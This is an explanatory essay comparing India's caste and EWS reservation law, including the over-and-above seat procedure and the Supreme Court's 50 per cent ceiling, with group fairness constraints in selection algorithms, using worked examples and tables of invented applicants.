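# Indian Reservation Law and Group-Aware Algorithmic Fairness

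## How India reserves seats and how algorithms are made group-aware

Since 1950, India's national reservation system has set aside a fixed share of public jobs and college seats for members of named groups, most of them castes and tribes that the rest of society long kept out of schools and offices. Algorithmic fairness is a much newer branch of computer science that studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people acceptably. One of its standard tools is the group fairness constraint, a condition that the designer sets on an algorithm's results for each group, for example that women must receive at least a third of the positions. Both subjects start from a situation in which more people want something than can have it, a score ranks them, and very few members of some groups are near the top.

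### The reserved categories

Four categories have quotas. The Scheduled Castes (SC) are the castes that Hindu society treated as untouchable and placed beneath all four of its traditional orders. The Scheduled Tribes (ST) are tribal minorities. Aygün and Turhan (2020) recount in *Designing Direct Matching Mechanisms for India with Comprehensive Affirmative Action* that both groups had to take menial work and could not use common goods. The Other Backward Classes (OBC) come from the lowest of the four orders. They are a far larger and more varied group, and some of their castes own land and have real influence. The Economically Weaker Sections (EWS) are poor people who belong to none of the other three categories. Everyone else is in the general category.

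Membership of SC, ST or OBC depends on official lists, which differ from state to state. The President notifies the lists, and only Parliament can then add or remove a group, as the Supreme Court of India summarised in *The State of Punjab & Ors. Versus Davinder Singh & Ors* (2024).

In central government jobs open to applicants from across the country, 15 per cent of posts are reserved for SC, 7.5 per cent for ST and 27 per cent for OBC. A minister confirmed these figures in *Vacancies of Reserved Category* (2024), a written answer in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament. The Government of India (2019) added 10 per cent for EWS in vacancies notified from 1 February 2019. The remaining 40.5 per cent of seats are open, and everyone, including members of reserved categories, competes for them on score.

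The SC and ST shares date from 1982. The OBC quota began in central jobs in 1993 and in central universities in 2008, and it caused the most controversy because of its size. The SC, ST and OBC shares add up to 49.5 per cent, just under the Supreme Court's 50 per cent ceiling, and the EWS quota takes the total above it. States set their own shares for state posts. For example, the Punjab law that the Court considered in *Davinder Singh* reserved 25 per cent for Scheduled Castes and 12 per cent for Backward Classes.

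### What the Constitution permits

Article 14 of the *Constitution of India* prohibits the State from denying anyone equality before the law or the equal protection of the laws. Article 15(1) prohibits it from discriminating against a citizen on grounds "only" of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. Article 16(1) guarantees equality of opportunity in public employment. Read alone, these articles could suggest that Indian law requires group-blind selection, meaning a decision rule that may not use a person's group membership.

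Articles 15(4) and 16(4) of the Indian Constitution allow the State to give special treatment to disadvantaged groups. Under Article 15(4), which Parliament added in 1951, nothing in Article 15 prevents special provision for the advancement of socially and educationally backward classes or of the Scheduled Castes and Tribes. Article 16(4), which was in the original text, covers public jobs and explicitly mentions reservation. It applies only if the class is backward and the State has formed the opinion that the class is inadequately represented in public employment. Much of the later litigation concerns what evidence the State needs for that opinion.

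Both clauses use the phrase "nothing in this article shall prevent". On its face, this wording permits quotas but does not require them. Articles 15(6) and 16(6), added with the EWS quota in 2019, follow the same pattern and cap that quota at ten per cent, on top of existing reservations.

Article 335, however, requires governments to take the claims of Scheduled Castes and Tribes into account in making appointments, but "consistently with the maintenance of efficiency of administration". This concern resembles the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in computer science. Parliament added a proviso in 2000 that allows lower qualifying marks or standards of evaluation for these groups when the State reserves promotions. The article does not mention OBCs.

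### Two steps and ten applicants

In India's basic procedure for filling seats, officials first fill the open seats in order of score from applicants of every category. They then fill each category's quota, again in order of score, from members who did not get an open seat. Aygün and Turhan (2026), in *Reconciling Affirmative Action and Merit in India*, trace the procedure to the Supreme Court's 1992 judgment in *Indra Sawhney v. Union of India* and note that India has used it for decades.

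Suppose ten people apply for five posts, of which three are open, one is for OBC and one is for SC. (The names and marks are invented, and the shares are rounded to suit so small a number.)

| Applicant | Category | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | General | 94 | Open seat |
| Bilal | OBC | 91 | Open seat |
| Chitra | General | 88 | Open seat |
| Dev | General | 85 | No seat |
| Esha | General | 82 | No seat |
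| Farid | OBC | 79 | OBC seat |
| Gita | SC | 76 | SC seat |
| Hari | OBC | 73 | No seat |
| Indu | General | 70 | No seat |
| Jaya | SC | 67 | No seat |

Asha, Bilal and Chitra have the three highest scores and take the open seats. Bilal is OBC, but that makes no difference at this stage. The OBC seat then goes to Farid, the highest-scoring remaining OBC applicant, and the SC seat goes to Gita. Without quotas, Dev and Esha would have taken those two seats.

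The order of the steps affects who gets a seat. If officials had filled the quotas first, Bilal would have taken the OBC seat as the top OBC scorer and Gita the SC seat, and the three open seats would have gone to Asha, Chitra and Dev. Dev would have won a seat instead of Farid, with the same five posts and quotas. Filling the open seats first means that a member of a reserved category who wins on score does not use up the quota. Indian law requires this, and lawyers and economists describe such quotas as "over and above" the open seats that members win for themselves. The formal model in *Matching with Generalized Sequential Choice Rules* (2023) uses the same rule. These quotas are called vertical reservations. Horizontal reservations, which guarantee seats for women and disabled people, apply within each category and do count the seats that members win on score.

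Aygün and Turhan prove that this is the only procedure that satisfies three principles they draw from *Indra Sawhney*. The over-and-above principle gives the open seats to the highest scorers, whatever their category. Quota-filling means that no reserved seat stays empty while an eligible member of the category is without a seat. Within-category fairness means that nobody loses a seat to a lower scorer from the same category. In the table, over-and-above determines who holds the three open seats, quota-filling requires that both reserved seats be filled, and within-category fairness gives those seats to Farid rather than Hari and to Gita rather than Jaya. Dev has no complaint against Farid under any of these principles, because they belong to different categories and Farid's seat is reserved.

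An applicant chooses whether to declare a category. Reserved-category members who don't declare one compete for open seats only. If Farid had not declared a category, the OBC seat would have gone to Hari. Some people choose not to declare, partly because institutions publish which type of seat each person got. Aygün and Turhan cite a survey at one of the elite Indian Institutes of Technology in which 21 per cent of SC and ST students found fellow students' attitudes hostile, compared with none in the general category. They also quote an anonymous applicant, ranked second nationally, who hid SC membership and wanted to be treated as a general candidate. That account is an anecdote, but it shows that the group label in this system is something a person claims, with a certificate to back it, and that claiming it can have social drawbacks.

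### Selection algorithms and three constraints on them

In these cases, a selection algorithm takes each applicant's score and a fixed number of positions, and finds the cut-off score at which the positions run out. The score may be an exam mark or a machine-learning model's prediction of how well the applicant will do. A group-blind algorithm applies the same cut-off to everyone. For the ten applicants above, the cut-off would be 82, and the algorithm would select four general-category applicants, one OBC applicant and no SC applicants.

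A group-aware algorithm may use group membership, and a fairness constraint specifies what it should aim for. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines group fairness as equalising some statistic across groups, such as the rate of positive outcomes. Two of the constraints below fit that definition, but the minimum share does not quite fit because it sets a floor without equalising anything.

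For a group g, let N(g) be the number of its members who apply and S(g) the number who get a position. *Selection-rate parity*, or demographic parity, requires the same success rate in any two groups a and b:

S(a) / N(a) = S(b) / N(b)

In the example, the two-step procedure gives selection rates of 2/5 for the general category, 2/3 for OBC and 1/2 for SC, so it fails the test. Under the single cut-off, the rates would be 4/5, 1/3 and 0. Exact parity is impossible here because it would require selecting half of each group, and the general category has five applicants. Designers usually accept some difference between the rates.

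*Equal true-positive rates* look only at people who deserve the position, on some definition of deserving. Let Q(g) be the number of applicants in the group who would in fact do the job well, and T(g) the number of those who get it. The constraint is:

T(a) / Q(a) = T(b) / Q(b)

Suppose that Asha, Chitra, Dev, Farid, Gita and Jaya would do well in the job and the other four, including Bilal despite a high mark, would not. Of those who would do well, the two-step procedure selects 2/3 in the general category, 1/1 in OBC and 1/2 in SC. A single cut-off selects 3/3, 0/1 and 0/2. Computer scientists call the constraint that these fractions be equal across groups "equal opportunity", an unfortunate name here because the equality of opportunity in Article 16(1) is a much broader idea. Q(g) is not known when the decision is made, and it may never be known for the people who are not selected, since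 nobody sees them do the job. The two-step procedure uses only marks and categories.

A *minimum share* reserves a proportion m(g) of the k positions:

S(g) / k ≥ m(g)

The two-step procedure passes with m set at one fifth each for OBC and SC, because OBC applicants hold two of the five posts and SC applicants hold one.

The Indian procedure is a group-aware selection rule that guarantees each category a minimum number of seats, provided that enough eligible applicants apply. It is stricter than the minimum share that a programmer would normally write down. Filling the quotas first selects Asha, Bilal, Chitra, Dev and Gita, which satisfies the same inequality and follows the ranking more closely, but leaves out Farid, whom the Indian procedure selects. If q(g) is the size of a group's quota and W(g) the number of open seats its members win, the two-step procedure selects S(g) = q(g) + W(g)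 members of the group, whereas the minimum-share constraint is satisfied by S(g) = q(g). Translating "27 per cent reservation" into "at least 27 per cent of positions" therefore changes the policy.

The procedure also amounts to a separate cut-off for each group. In the example, the cut-offs are 88 for the general category, 79 for OBC and 76 for SC, and an applicant gets a post exactly when their score reaches the cut-off for their category. These three numbers are enough to reproduce the whole result, even without knowing that open seats exist. The reserved cut-offs are always lower than the open one, because everybody still waiting after the open seats are filled scores below everybody who holds one. Aygün and Turhan (2023) point out in *The Over-and-Above Implementation of Reserve Policy in India* that the authorities behind technical-college admissions asked for reserved cut-offs to be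 lower. In the basic procedure, though, the exact cut-offs depend on who applies that year and how well they do. Fixing them in advance would create a different system, which could select too many people or leave seats empty.

### Earlier work that joins the two subjects

*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to connect reservation with algorithmic fairness. The Google Research team interviewed 36 researchers, lawyers and activists who work with marginalised Indian communities, and examined algorithms already in use there. They concluded that Western fairness methods do not carry over unchanged. Half the population lacks internet access, and data sets leave out much of this group. Women often borrow phones, so a record may not correspond to one person. A motorbike is a sign of wealth in a village but not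 in Mumbai. Surnames can reveal caste, but there is no large public data set of Indian names to test a model on.

They also argue that popular constraints such as equal opportunity come out of American law and ways of thinking, and that India has its own approach to justice to draw on. Nearly all their respondents brought up reservation as a technique for algorithmic fairness. The paper is persuasive about the data problems, but its discussion of reservation is brief and suggestive. The evidence is what a few dozen experts thought worth raising, and the paper does not work out how a quota would enter a model. College admission in India means matching students to hundreds of programmes under quotas. Economists had studied this problem but, according to the paper, fairness researchers in computing had not taken it up.

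Economists have continued this work in the vocabulary of market design, as the papers by Aygün and Turhan show. On the legal side, Nguyen and colleagues built a framework for auditing American tools that predict reoffending, then extended it to the European Union, China and India, where they link reservation to group parity. That link is loose, because parity compares success rates among applicants and reservation sets shares of seats. The quotas are also only partly proportional to population. By the figures that Sambasivan and colleagues give, Scheduled Castes are 17 per cent of Indians and Scheduled Tribes 8 per cent, close to their quotas of 15 and 7.5 per cent. But the quota for Other Backward Classes (OBCs) is 27 per cent, although they make up 40 per cent of the population on the same figures and 52 per cent on a government commission's estimate from the 1931 census.

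Reservation sets a floor on a group's seats and uses separate cut-offs, but this leaves many details open. Indian judges have had to rule on how high the floor can be, whether a rich member of a poor caste qualifies, what happens to seats that no eligible candidate fills, and what data a government must produce before it reserves seats. A designer who adds a group constraint to an allocation algorithm makes the same choices, often in settings that applicants never see. The question is which of the Indian answers also apply to algorithms and which depend on India's examinations, castes and constitution.

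## The 50 per cent ceiling: Indra Sawhney (1992)

The Constitution of 1950 allowed governments to reserve posts but did not limit how many. Judges set a limit over the next four decades, mostly in cases brought by people who had lost a place to someone with a lower mark.

### From Champakam Dorairajan to N. M. Thomas

In *State of Madras v. Champakam Dorairajan* (1951), a Brahmin woman challenged the order by which Madras filled its medical and engineering colleges. Of every fourteen seats, the order gave six to non-Brahmin Hindus, two each to backward Hindus, Brahmins and Harijans (a name then used for the untouchable castes), one to Anglo-Indians and Indian Christians, and one to Muslims. It left no open seats, so a Brahmin could compete for only one seat in seven, whatever their marks. The Supreme Court struck the order down. Article 16 allowed reservation in public jobs, but Article 15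 had no similar clause for colleges. Parliament added one, Article 15(4), within months.

In *M. R. Balaji v. State of Mysore* (1963), five judges of the Court set a rough limit on reservations under Article 15(4), the clause added twelve years earlier. Mysore had reserved 68 per cent of its engineering and medical seats, under lists that counted nearly 90 per cent of the state's people as backward. The judges treated Article 15(4) as an exception to the ban on discrimination, and reasoned that an exception could not exclude the rest of society. "Speaking generally and in a broad way", they wrote, a special provision should be less than 50 per cent, and how much less would depend on the circumstances. The passage survives mainly because the Supreme Court of India's *Indra Sawhney Etc. Etc vs Union Of India And Others* (1992) reproduced it at length.

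*T. Devadasan v. Union of India* (1964) turned this loose remark into a numerical limit. At the time, the central government reserved 12.5 per cent of vacancies for Scheduled Castes and 5 per cent for Scheduled Tribes, and it carried unfilled reserved posts forward for up to two years. In 1960 it announced 48 promotions to a grade in its secretariat. Because 28 reserved posts had accumulated, 32 of the 48 were reserved. It appointed 45 people, of whom 29 (64 per cent) were from these groups.

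The majority explained the problem with rounder figures. Suppose a service has 100 vacancies a year and reserves 18, and no suitable reserved candidate appears for two years. In the third year, the 36 unfilled posts are added to that year's 18, so 54 posts are reserved and 46 remain for everyone else. The majority held that the Constitution guarantees equal opportunity to each individual on every occasion of recruitment, so each year must be considered separately. It struck down the whole carry-forward rule.

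Justice Subba Rao dissented, arguing that a first-class racehorse and an ordinary horse that start from the same line have equal opportunity only in theory. He read Article 16(4) as an emphatic statement of what Article 16(1)'s guarantee of equal opportunity already contained.

A majority adopted that view in *State of Kerala v. N. M. Thomas* (1976), which did not involve a quota. Kerala's lower division clerks had to pass certain tests before promotion. Many SC and ST clerks had not passed and remained in the lower grade, so the state excused them from the tests for a limited period. The Kerala High Court held that Article 16(4) allowed only the reservation of posts, not milder measures. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, and four judges held that Article 16(1) itself permits the State to treat unequally placed people differently. Justice Fazal Ali called the 50 per cent limit "a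 rule of caution". He wrote that if backward classes made up 80 per cent of a state's population, the state could lawfully reserve 80 per cent of its jobs for them.

If reservation is an exception to equality, selection by score is the norm and a quota is a departure that the State must keep small. A limit below one half then follows almost by definition, because an exception that covers most cases has become the rule. If reservation is a form of equality, ranking everyone on a single scale has no special standing when people start from very different positions. The State may then use milder tools than quotas, or reserve posts for groups that Article 16(4) leaves out, such as disabled people, but this reading does not imply a particular ceiling. Fairness researchers are divided in a similar way. Some treat a group constraint as something to trade off against accuracy, and others treat it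 as part of what makes an allocation good.

After *Thomas*, it was unclear whether the 50 per cent rule still applied. In *K. C. Vasanth Kumar v. State of Karnataka* (1985), two Supreme Court judges reached opposite conclusions on the question.

### The case and its nine judges

In 1979 the government appointed the Mandal Commission to identify India's socially and educationally backward classes. The commission scored castes and communities on eleven indicators, with three points for each social indicator, two for each educational indicator and one for each economic indicator. Any group with at least 11 of the possible 22 points counted as backward. The commission estimated that these groups made up 52 per cent of the population and recommended reserving 27 per cent of central posts for them.

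The government did not adopt the quota until 13 August 1990, a decade later. Violent protests followed, in which some young people burned themselves to death. *Indra Sawhney and Ors. Etc. Etc. v. Union of India and Ors* (1992), the official law report of the case, records that the Supreme Court of India suspended the order while it heard the challenges. A new government came to power in 1991 and amended the scheme, giving poorer members of the backward classes priority for the 27 per cent quota and adding 10 per cent for poor people whom no existing quota covered.

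Nine judges heard the case, enough to overrule every earlier decision on the subject. Six upheld the 27 per cent quota. Justice Jeevan Reddy wrote for four of the six, and Justices Pandian and Sawant agreed with most of the result in separate opinions. Justices Thommen, Kuldip Singh and Sahai dissented.

Jeevan Reddy's opinion held that the government could create a quota by executive order, without a statute. The government could start with castes when identifying backward classes, because a caste in India is often a social class, but each caste still had to pass a test of backwardness. It also had to exclude the better-off members of the Other Backward Classes. The Court struck down the extra 10 per cent quota for the poor because it held that economic criteria alone cannot identify a backward class. It also ruled out quotas in promotions, though Parliament later restored them for Scheduled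 Castes and Tribes.

The four judges agreed with *Thomas* on the nature of reservation. They held that the State could have reserved posts for backward classes even without Article 16(4), and that the clause only "puts the matter beyond any doubt". They returned to *Balaji* on the amount, holding that reservations for backward classes should not exceed 50 per cent, except in extraordinary situations.

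### Why one half?

In *Balaji*, the Supreme Court derived its limit from the idea that reservation was an exception. The 1992 majority rejected that idea but kept the limit, so it needed other reasons for it.

Jeevan Reddy began with the text of Article 16(4), which is about "adequate" representation, and pointed out that the Constitution provides for proportionate representation only in the reserved seats of legislatures. This is a good answer to the claim that a group with 52 per cent of the population must have 52 per cent of the posts, but it does not establish a maximum, because adequate representation might require 30 per cent of the posts in one service and 60 per cent in another. He then argued that the State must use every power reasonably, and asked what could be more reasonable than a limit of 50 per cent, which assumes the point he needed to prove.

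He also wanted to balance Article 16(1)'s guarantee to each citizen against Article 16(4)'s provision for some. This explains why there should be a limit, and an even split is an obviously appealing compromise. But everyone may compete for the open half, so the two halves are not shares for two rival groups.

The best support for the figure is historical. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted the Constitution, told the Constituent Assembly that reservation must be "confined to a minority of seats". He gave the example of a State that reserved 70 per cent of its posts, which he thought could not count as equality of opportunity. A minority does mean less than half, but this is one speech, and the 70 per cent example shows only that some figures are too high. Elsewhere in the opinion, Jeevan Reddy accepted that the Assembly's debates do not bind the Court, although he gave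 Ambedkar's words more weight than other members'.

The Mandal Commission derived its 27 per cent quota from the 50 per cent ceiling, which was not itself calculated from anything. The Commission put the group receiving the quota at 52 per cent of the population, but earlier judgments had kept total reservations below half, and the SC and ST quotas already took 22.5 per cent. The largest whole number that could be added without reaching 50 was 27. The Court then found that the total of 49.5 per cent was within reasonable limits.

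The 50 per cent ceiling can be useful even if the number is arbitrary. If the only standard were that quotas be "reasonable", every state would have had to litigate its own percentage, and officials and applicants could not have known the answer beforehand. A limit of one half is also easy to remember, and it keeps at least half of posts open to everybody. This seems a better defence of the ceiling than the ones in the judgment, though it supports having a fixed limit more than it supports setting that limit at 50 per cent.

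The exception is much vaguer. The Supreme Court of India gave a single illustration: people in "far-flung and remote areas", outside the mainstream of national life, might need different treatment because of conditions peculiar to them. A government relying on the exception would have to use extreme caution and make out a special case. The judges did not set a higher maximum for such situations or say what evidence would establish a special case. A large backward population can hardly be enough, since the judges had rejected proportional representation. Under-representation can hardly be enough either, because Article 16(4) already requires it before a government may reserve any posts, so the ceiling would never apply.

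### What counts towards the half

The 50 per cent ceiling applies to vertical reservations but not to horizontal ones, such as those for disabled people. Relaxed standards do not count towards it either, though they can have a large effect. In *Thomas*, a temporary exemption from tests had helped SC and ST clerks win 34 of 51 promotions in 1972, although no posts were reserved.

The judges also had to decide whether the 50 per cent limit applied to each year's vacancies or to the whole service. They imagined a service of 1,000 posts in which reserved groups should hold 500 (270 OBC, 150 SC and 80 ST) but hold only 75 (50, 20 and 5), a shortfall of 425. If the limit applied to the whole service, the government could reserve every vacancy until it had made up the shortfall. At 50 vacancies a year, that would take eight and a half years, or longer if any reserved-category employees left in the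 meantime. General-category applicants in those years would pass the age limit without having had a chance to compete. The Court therefore applied the limit to each year's vacancies. With 25 of the 50 vacancies reserved each year, making up the shortfall would take seventeen years if no reserved-category employee left and reserved-category applicants won no open posts.

The designer of an algorithm that allocates places in rounds faces the same choice. Constraining the running total corrects past imbalance faster than constraining each round, but it puts today's applicants at a disadvantage that the per-round constraint avoids.

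The Court also applied the year rule to overrule *Devadasan*, holding that only the excess over 50 per cent in a given year was unlawful. Carrying posts forward does not breach the ceiling if the total stays under half, as when nine posts from each of two earlier years join 18 new ones to make 36 in 100. Article 16(4B), which Parliament added in 2000, treats carried-forward vacancies as a separate class and leaves them out of the ceiling for the year in which officials fill them, so the 54 reserved posts that alarmed the judges in 1964 would be lawful today.

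### The quota for the poor

The EWS quota, introduced by constitutional amendment in 2019, revived the 10 per cent reservation for the poor that the Court had struck down in 1992. It raised total reservation in central jobs to 59.5 per cent. In *Janhit Abhiyan v. Union of India*, decided on 7 November 2022, the Supreme Court upheld the amendment by three votes to two.

The Court can invalidate a constitutional amendment only if it damages the Constitution's "basic structure", the essential features that Parliament may not remove. This test is much harder for a challenger to meet than the one for ordinary laws. Justices Maheshwari, Trivedi and Pardiwala held that poverty is a disadvantage the State may address through reservation, without reference to caste. They also held that leaving out SC, ST and OBC applicants did not discriminate against them, because they already had quotas. The majority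 regarded the 50 per cent ceiling as flexible and, in any case, as applying only to quotas for backward classes under the older clauses.

Justice Bhat dissented, joined by Chief Justice Lalit. They objected mainly that the amendment created a benefit for the poor but excluded most poor people from it by caste. According to the dissent, 48 per cent of Scheduled Tribes, 38 per cent of Scheduled Castes and 33 per cent of Other Backward Classes lived below the poverty line, compared with 18 per cent of the general category. They also held that reservation in public jobs exists to give a voice in government to groups that lack one, and that a test of individual income cannot serve that purpose.

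The effect is easier to see as a count of the posts that each person may compete for in every 1,000.

| Applicant | Before the EWS quota | After it |
|---|---|---|
| General category, not poor | 505 | 405 |
| General category, poor (EWS) | 505 | 505 |
| OBC | 775 | 675 |
| SC | 655 | 555 |
| ST | 580 | 480 |

A poor SC applicant loses access to 100 posts, as does a rich general-category applicant. A poor general-category applicant can still compete for the same 505 posts and now faces less competition for 100 of them. The majority could reply that the SC applicant can still compete for more posts, 555 against 505, but the extra posts compensate for caste, and the dissent's objection is about poverty.

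The majority's treatment of the ceiling in the EWS case is harder to reconcile with Indra Sawhney. If the limit is meant to preserve the individual's chance in open competition, the EWS quota reduces that chance as much as an extra 10 per cent for OBCs would. Confining the limit to backward classes keeps the 50 per cent figure but abandons the main reason for it.

### States above the ceiling

Tamil Nadu reserves 69 per cent: 30 for backward classes, 20 for most backward classes, 18 for Scheduled Castes and 1 for Scheduled Tribes. After *Indra Sawhney* the state passed a law to keep this total, and in 1994 Parliament put the law in the Ninth Schedule, a list in the Constitution that protects statutes from challenges under fundamental rights. In 2007, however, the Court decided that it could test later additions to the list, such as this one, against the Constitution's basic structure. A challenge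 to the Tamil Nadu law was still pending when the Court decided *Janhit Abhiyan*, and Justice Bhat warned that the majority's remarks on the ceiling might settle it in advance. The quota was still in place in November 2026, when a minister in neighbouring Karnataka asked why his state should not have the same protection, according to Prokerala's *K'taka govt files SLP in SC challenging HC verdict* (2026).

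In November 2023 Bihar raised its quotas for backward classes, SC and ST from 50 to 65 per cent without Ninth Schedule protection. The EWS quota brought the total to 75 per cent. A caste survey had found that backward and extremely backward classes made up 63 per cent of the state's people and Scheduled Castes almost 20 per cent, which was close to Fazal Ali's hypothetical state with a backward population of 80 per cent. The Patna High Court struck down the increase on 20 June 2024, holding that the state had relied on population share instead of asking whether the groups were adequately represented. The Supreme Court agreed that July to hear Bihar's appeal but refused to suspend the ruling.

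The most recent ruling concerns Karnataka, formerly Mysore, the state that lost *Balaji*. A 2022 law raised its SC quota from 15 to 17 per cent and its ST quota from 3 to 7 per cent, taking the total from 50 to 56. The state argued that more than 90 per cent of its people belonged to SC, ST and OBC communities, almost the proportion that its lists had covered in 1963. The Karnataka High Court rejected this argument on 12 October 2026. The judges held that a government's opinion that a class is under-represented allows it to reserve posts within the limit but not to exceed it, according to The News Minute's *Karnataka HC strikes down 56% reservation, says SC/ST quota hike breaches*. The Court struck down the provision on college seats only "insofar as it takes the aggregate reservation beyond the ceiling", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Karnataka HC Strikes Down Enhanced SC/ST Quota Provisions,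 Cites 50% Ceiling* (2026).

Karnataka appealed to the Supreme Court on 28 October. It had approved recruitment to 56,432 posts in February and is holding back the disputed 6 per cent until a final verdict, according to Prokerala's *K'taka govt moves SC against HC verdict quashing SC/ST reservation hike* (2026). If the 6 per cent applies to all the posts, about 3,400 jobs are on hold.

Whether a quota above 50 per cent survives has so far depended more on its legal form than on the disadvantage it addresses. The central government's 59.5 per cent rests on a constitutional amendment, and Tamil Nadu's 69 per cent on the Ninth Schedule. Bihar and Karnataka had only ordinary state laws, though their population figures were at least as striking.

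### A ceiling on a fairness constraint

The rule is short enough to write as a formula. With k posts and a quota of q(g) for each group that holds a vertical reservation:

Σ q(g) ≤ k / 2

The ceiling does not count W(g), the number of open posts that a group's members win, so it limits the strength of the constraint but not how many members of the group end up with posts. In the earlier example with ten applicants, two of the five posts were reserved, which is 40 per cent and lawful. Reserved-category applicants took three of the five because Bilal won an open post. A programmer who wrote the ceiling as "at most half of the positions may go to reserved groups" would have to remove Bilal, Farid or Gita, which would turn a guarantee of open competition into a quota for the general category.

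The four-fifths rule, the best-known numerical threshold in American employment law, measures the results of selection, whereas the Indian ceiling limits the remedy. Under the federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group. This triggers an inquiry in which the employer may still justify the procedure, whereas an Indian quota that exceeds the ceiling is normally invalid. Neither threshold came from a calculation of its likely harms and benefits. The same selection can satisfy one and fail the other. In the ten-applicant example, the general category's selection rate is 2/5 and the OBC rate is 2/3, so a quota that is lawful in India produces a ratio of 0.6, below four-fifths, although no agency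 would draw a conclusion from so few applicants.

The ceiling has a mathematical consequence that the judges did not discuss. Suppose that scores are never negative and that the open posts go to the highest scorers. The average score in the open posts is then at least as high as the average on the full list that a group-blind algorithm would choose. If at least half of the posts are open, their holders' total score is therefore at least half of that list's total, however weak the other appointments are. If a share r of the posts is reserved, the guaranteed fraction is 1 − r, which is only 40.5 per cent when r is 59.5 per cent. The total can fall that low only if everyone in a reserved post scores zero. In the ten-applicant example, the total score falls from 440 to 428, a loss of under 3 per cent.

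Many popular fairness constraints have no such floor. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) study algorithms that hand out a fixed number of places according to predicted success. They define the price of fairness by comparing the number of successful people selected with and without a constraint. This price can grow without limit when the algorithm knows much more about one group than about another.

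A hypothetical example shows why. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 would succeed, and there are 100 places in total. The algorithm can identify everyone in group A who would succeed, but it cannot tell group B's applicants apart, so a place given to B has a 10 per cent chance of going to someone who would succeed. Equal true-positive rates require the same number of successes from both groups, which means giving about 9 places to A and 91 to B. In a second version, each group has 10,000 applicants and still only 100 who would succeed, so a place given to B has a 1 per cent chance of going to one of them.

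| Rule | Places for A and B, first version | Successes, first version | Successes, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 and 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal true-positive rates | 9 and 91 | about 18 | about 2 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 and 50 | 55 | about 50 |
| Half the places reserved for B | 50 and 50 | 55 | about 50 |

Proportional fairness is a rule from economics that Bachmat and Livni Navon adapt to prediction. For two groups of equal size, it maximizes the product of the groups' success rates. They prove that in this case it keeps at least half of the successes an unconstrained algorithm would get, apart from a small allowance for errors in the predicted probabilities. They also propose a softer version of equal true-positive rates, which counts only the successes the algorithm could have found in a group by giving that group every place. With m groups, this version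 keeps at least 1/m of the unconstrained total.

For India's four reserved categories and the general category, 1/m would be a fifth. A quota under the 50 per cent ceiling keeps at least half, however many groups there are, because the guarantee comes entirely from the open posts. This is an advantage of capping the reserved share, and an applicant can check the cap without seeing the model.

A cap on reserved seats is a crude way to control lost accuracy, though. A 50 per cent quota hardly reduces accuracy where the groups' scores are close, while a 20 per cent quota can reduce it a good deal where the algorithm has little data on the people it must choose. A designer worried about accuracy would do better to cap the measured loss directly. Capping reserved seats makes sense for the Court's reason, which is to keep a substantial part of the competition open to every individual.

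## What quotas did to performance: engineering colleges and the Indian Railways

The losses calculated so far, such as the fall from 440 to 428 in the ten-applicant example, are losses of marks. They matter to a college or a public service only if people with lower marks later do worse in their studies or jobs. Indian judges assumed for decades that they do.

### Efficiency in the courts

Article 335 requires the claims of Scheduled Castes and Tribes to be considered consistently with efficient administration, and an early dispute over that requirement involved a railway. In *General Manager, Southern Railway v. Rangachari* (1962), the Supreme Court held that the State could reserve promotions as well as first appointments. Justice Gajendragadkar, for the majority, accepted that reservation "may theoretically and conceivably mean some impairment of efficiency". The two dissenters agreed about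 the impairment but considered it unacceptable. In 1968 the Court accepted that the government could confine promotion quotas to the two lower classes of post, on the ground that the upper two needed more efficient people.

In *Indra Sawhney*, the Supreme Court agreed with the *Rangachari* dissenters on promotions. Justice Jeevan Reddy added that some posts, such as professor, airline pilot and nuclear scientist, should be filled on merit alone.

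In *Davinder Singh*, the 2024 judgment in which the Supreme Court of India let states divide the SC quota, Chief Justice Chandrachud attacked the whole line of reasoning. His opinion, which one of the other six judges joined, reads Article 335 as a reminder to consider SC and ST claims, not as a limit on the power to reserve. Much of his argument relies on the proviso that Parliament added in 2000, which allows lower marks in promotions. He reasoned that if the Constitution allows lower marks without any breach of efficiency, then either marks do not measure efficiency or a minimum mark is enough to secure it. This doesn't follow, because the proviso only lifts a restriction, providing that nothing in the article "shall prevent" lower marks, and a legislature can lift a restriction knowing that efficiency will suffer.

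Chandrachud's argument about examinations is stronger. He had made it earlier in *Neil Aurelio Nunes v. Union of India* (2022), where two judges upheld the OBC quota in a national pool of postgraduate medical seats. A candidate's mark depends partly on schooling, coaching, and the books, accent and contacts that come with a family, so an exam isn't neutral just because everyone sits the same paper. He concluded that exams are a convenient way to share out places but a poor measure of merit, and that merit should itself include the social good of equality.

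Studies of grades and output can show whether an exam predicts later performance and whether it underrates one group. They cannot settle whether it is fair to rank people by skills that some of them had little chance to acquire. They also cannot test a definition of merit that includes equality, because a quota satisfies that definition whatever happens afterwards.

### Who gained and who lost in one state

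The best evidence on who benefits comes from the engineering entrance exam that one Indian state held in 1996. Bertrand, Hanna and Mullainathan (2009), in *Affirmative action in education*, obtained the marks of everyone who sat it. The state reserved 16 per cent of seats for SC, 21 per cent for ST and 14 per cent for OBC applicants, a total of 51 per cent, one point over the ceiling. The researchers estimated from enrolment records that the cut-offs, out of 900, were about 490 for upper-caste applicants, 419 for OBC and 182 for SC.

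Between 2004 and 2006 their interviewers tried to reach 1,984 of the applicants' households and interviewed 721. They left out the Scheduled Tribes because nearly all ST applicants had won a place. To work out who had gained and lost, the researchers put everyone on a single list, as if there had been no quotas. Between 49 and 59 per cent of the SC and OBC entrants in the sample owed their place to the quota, depending on how many upper-caste applicants would have accepted an offer. The table is based on a 70 per cent acceptance rate.

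| | Lost a place to the quota | Won a place through it |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly family income | 14,088 rupees | 8,340 rupees |
| Head of household has a master's degree | 41% | 14% |
| Went to an English-language private school | 59% | 35% |
| Women | 26% | 13% |

If only half would have accepted, the income gap narrows to 11,098 against 7,908 rupees, which is still large. On average, quotas in this state moved places from richer upper-caste families to poorer lower-caste ones, contrary to the common complaint that they take places from poor upper-caste families and give them to rich lower-caste ones.

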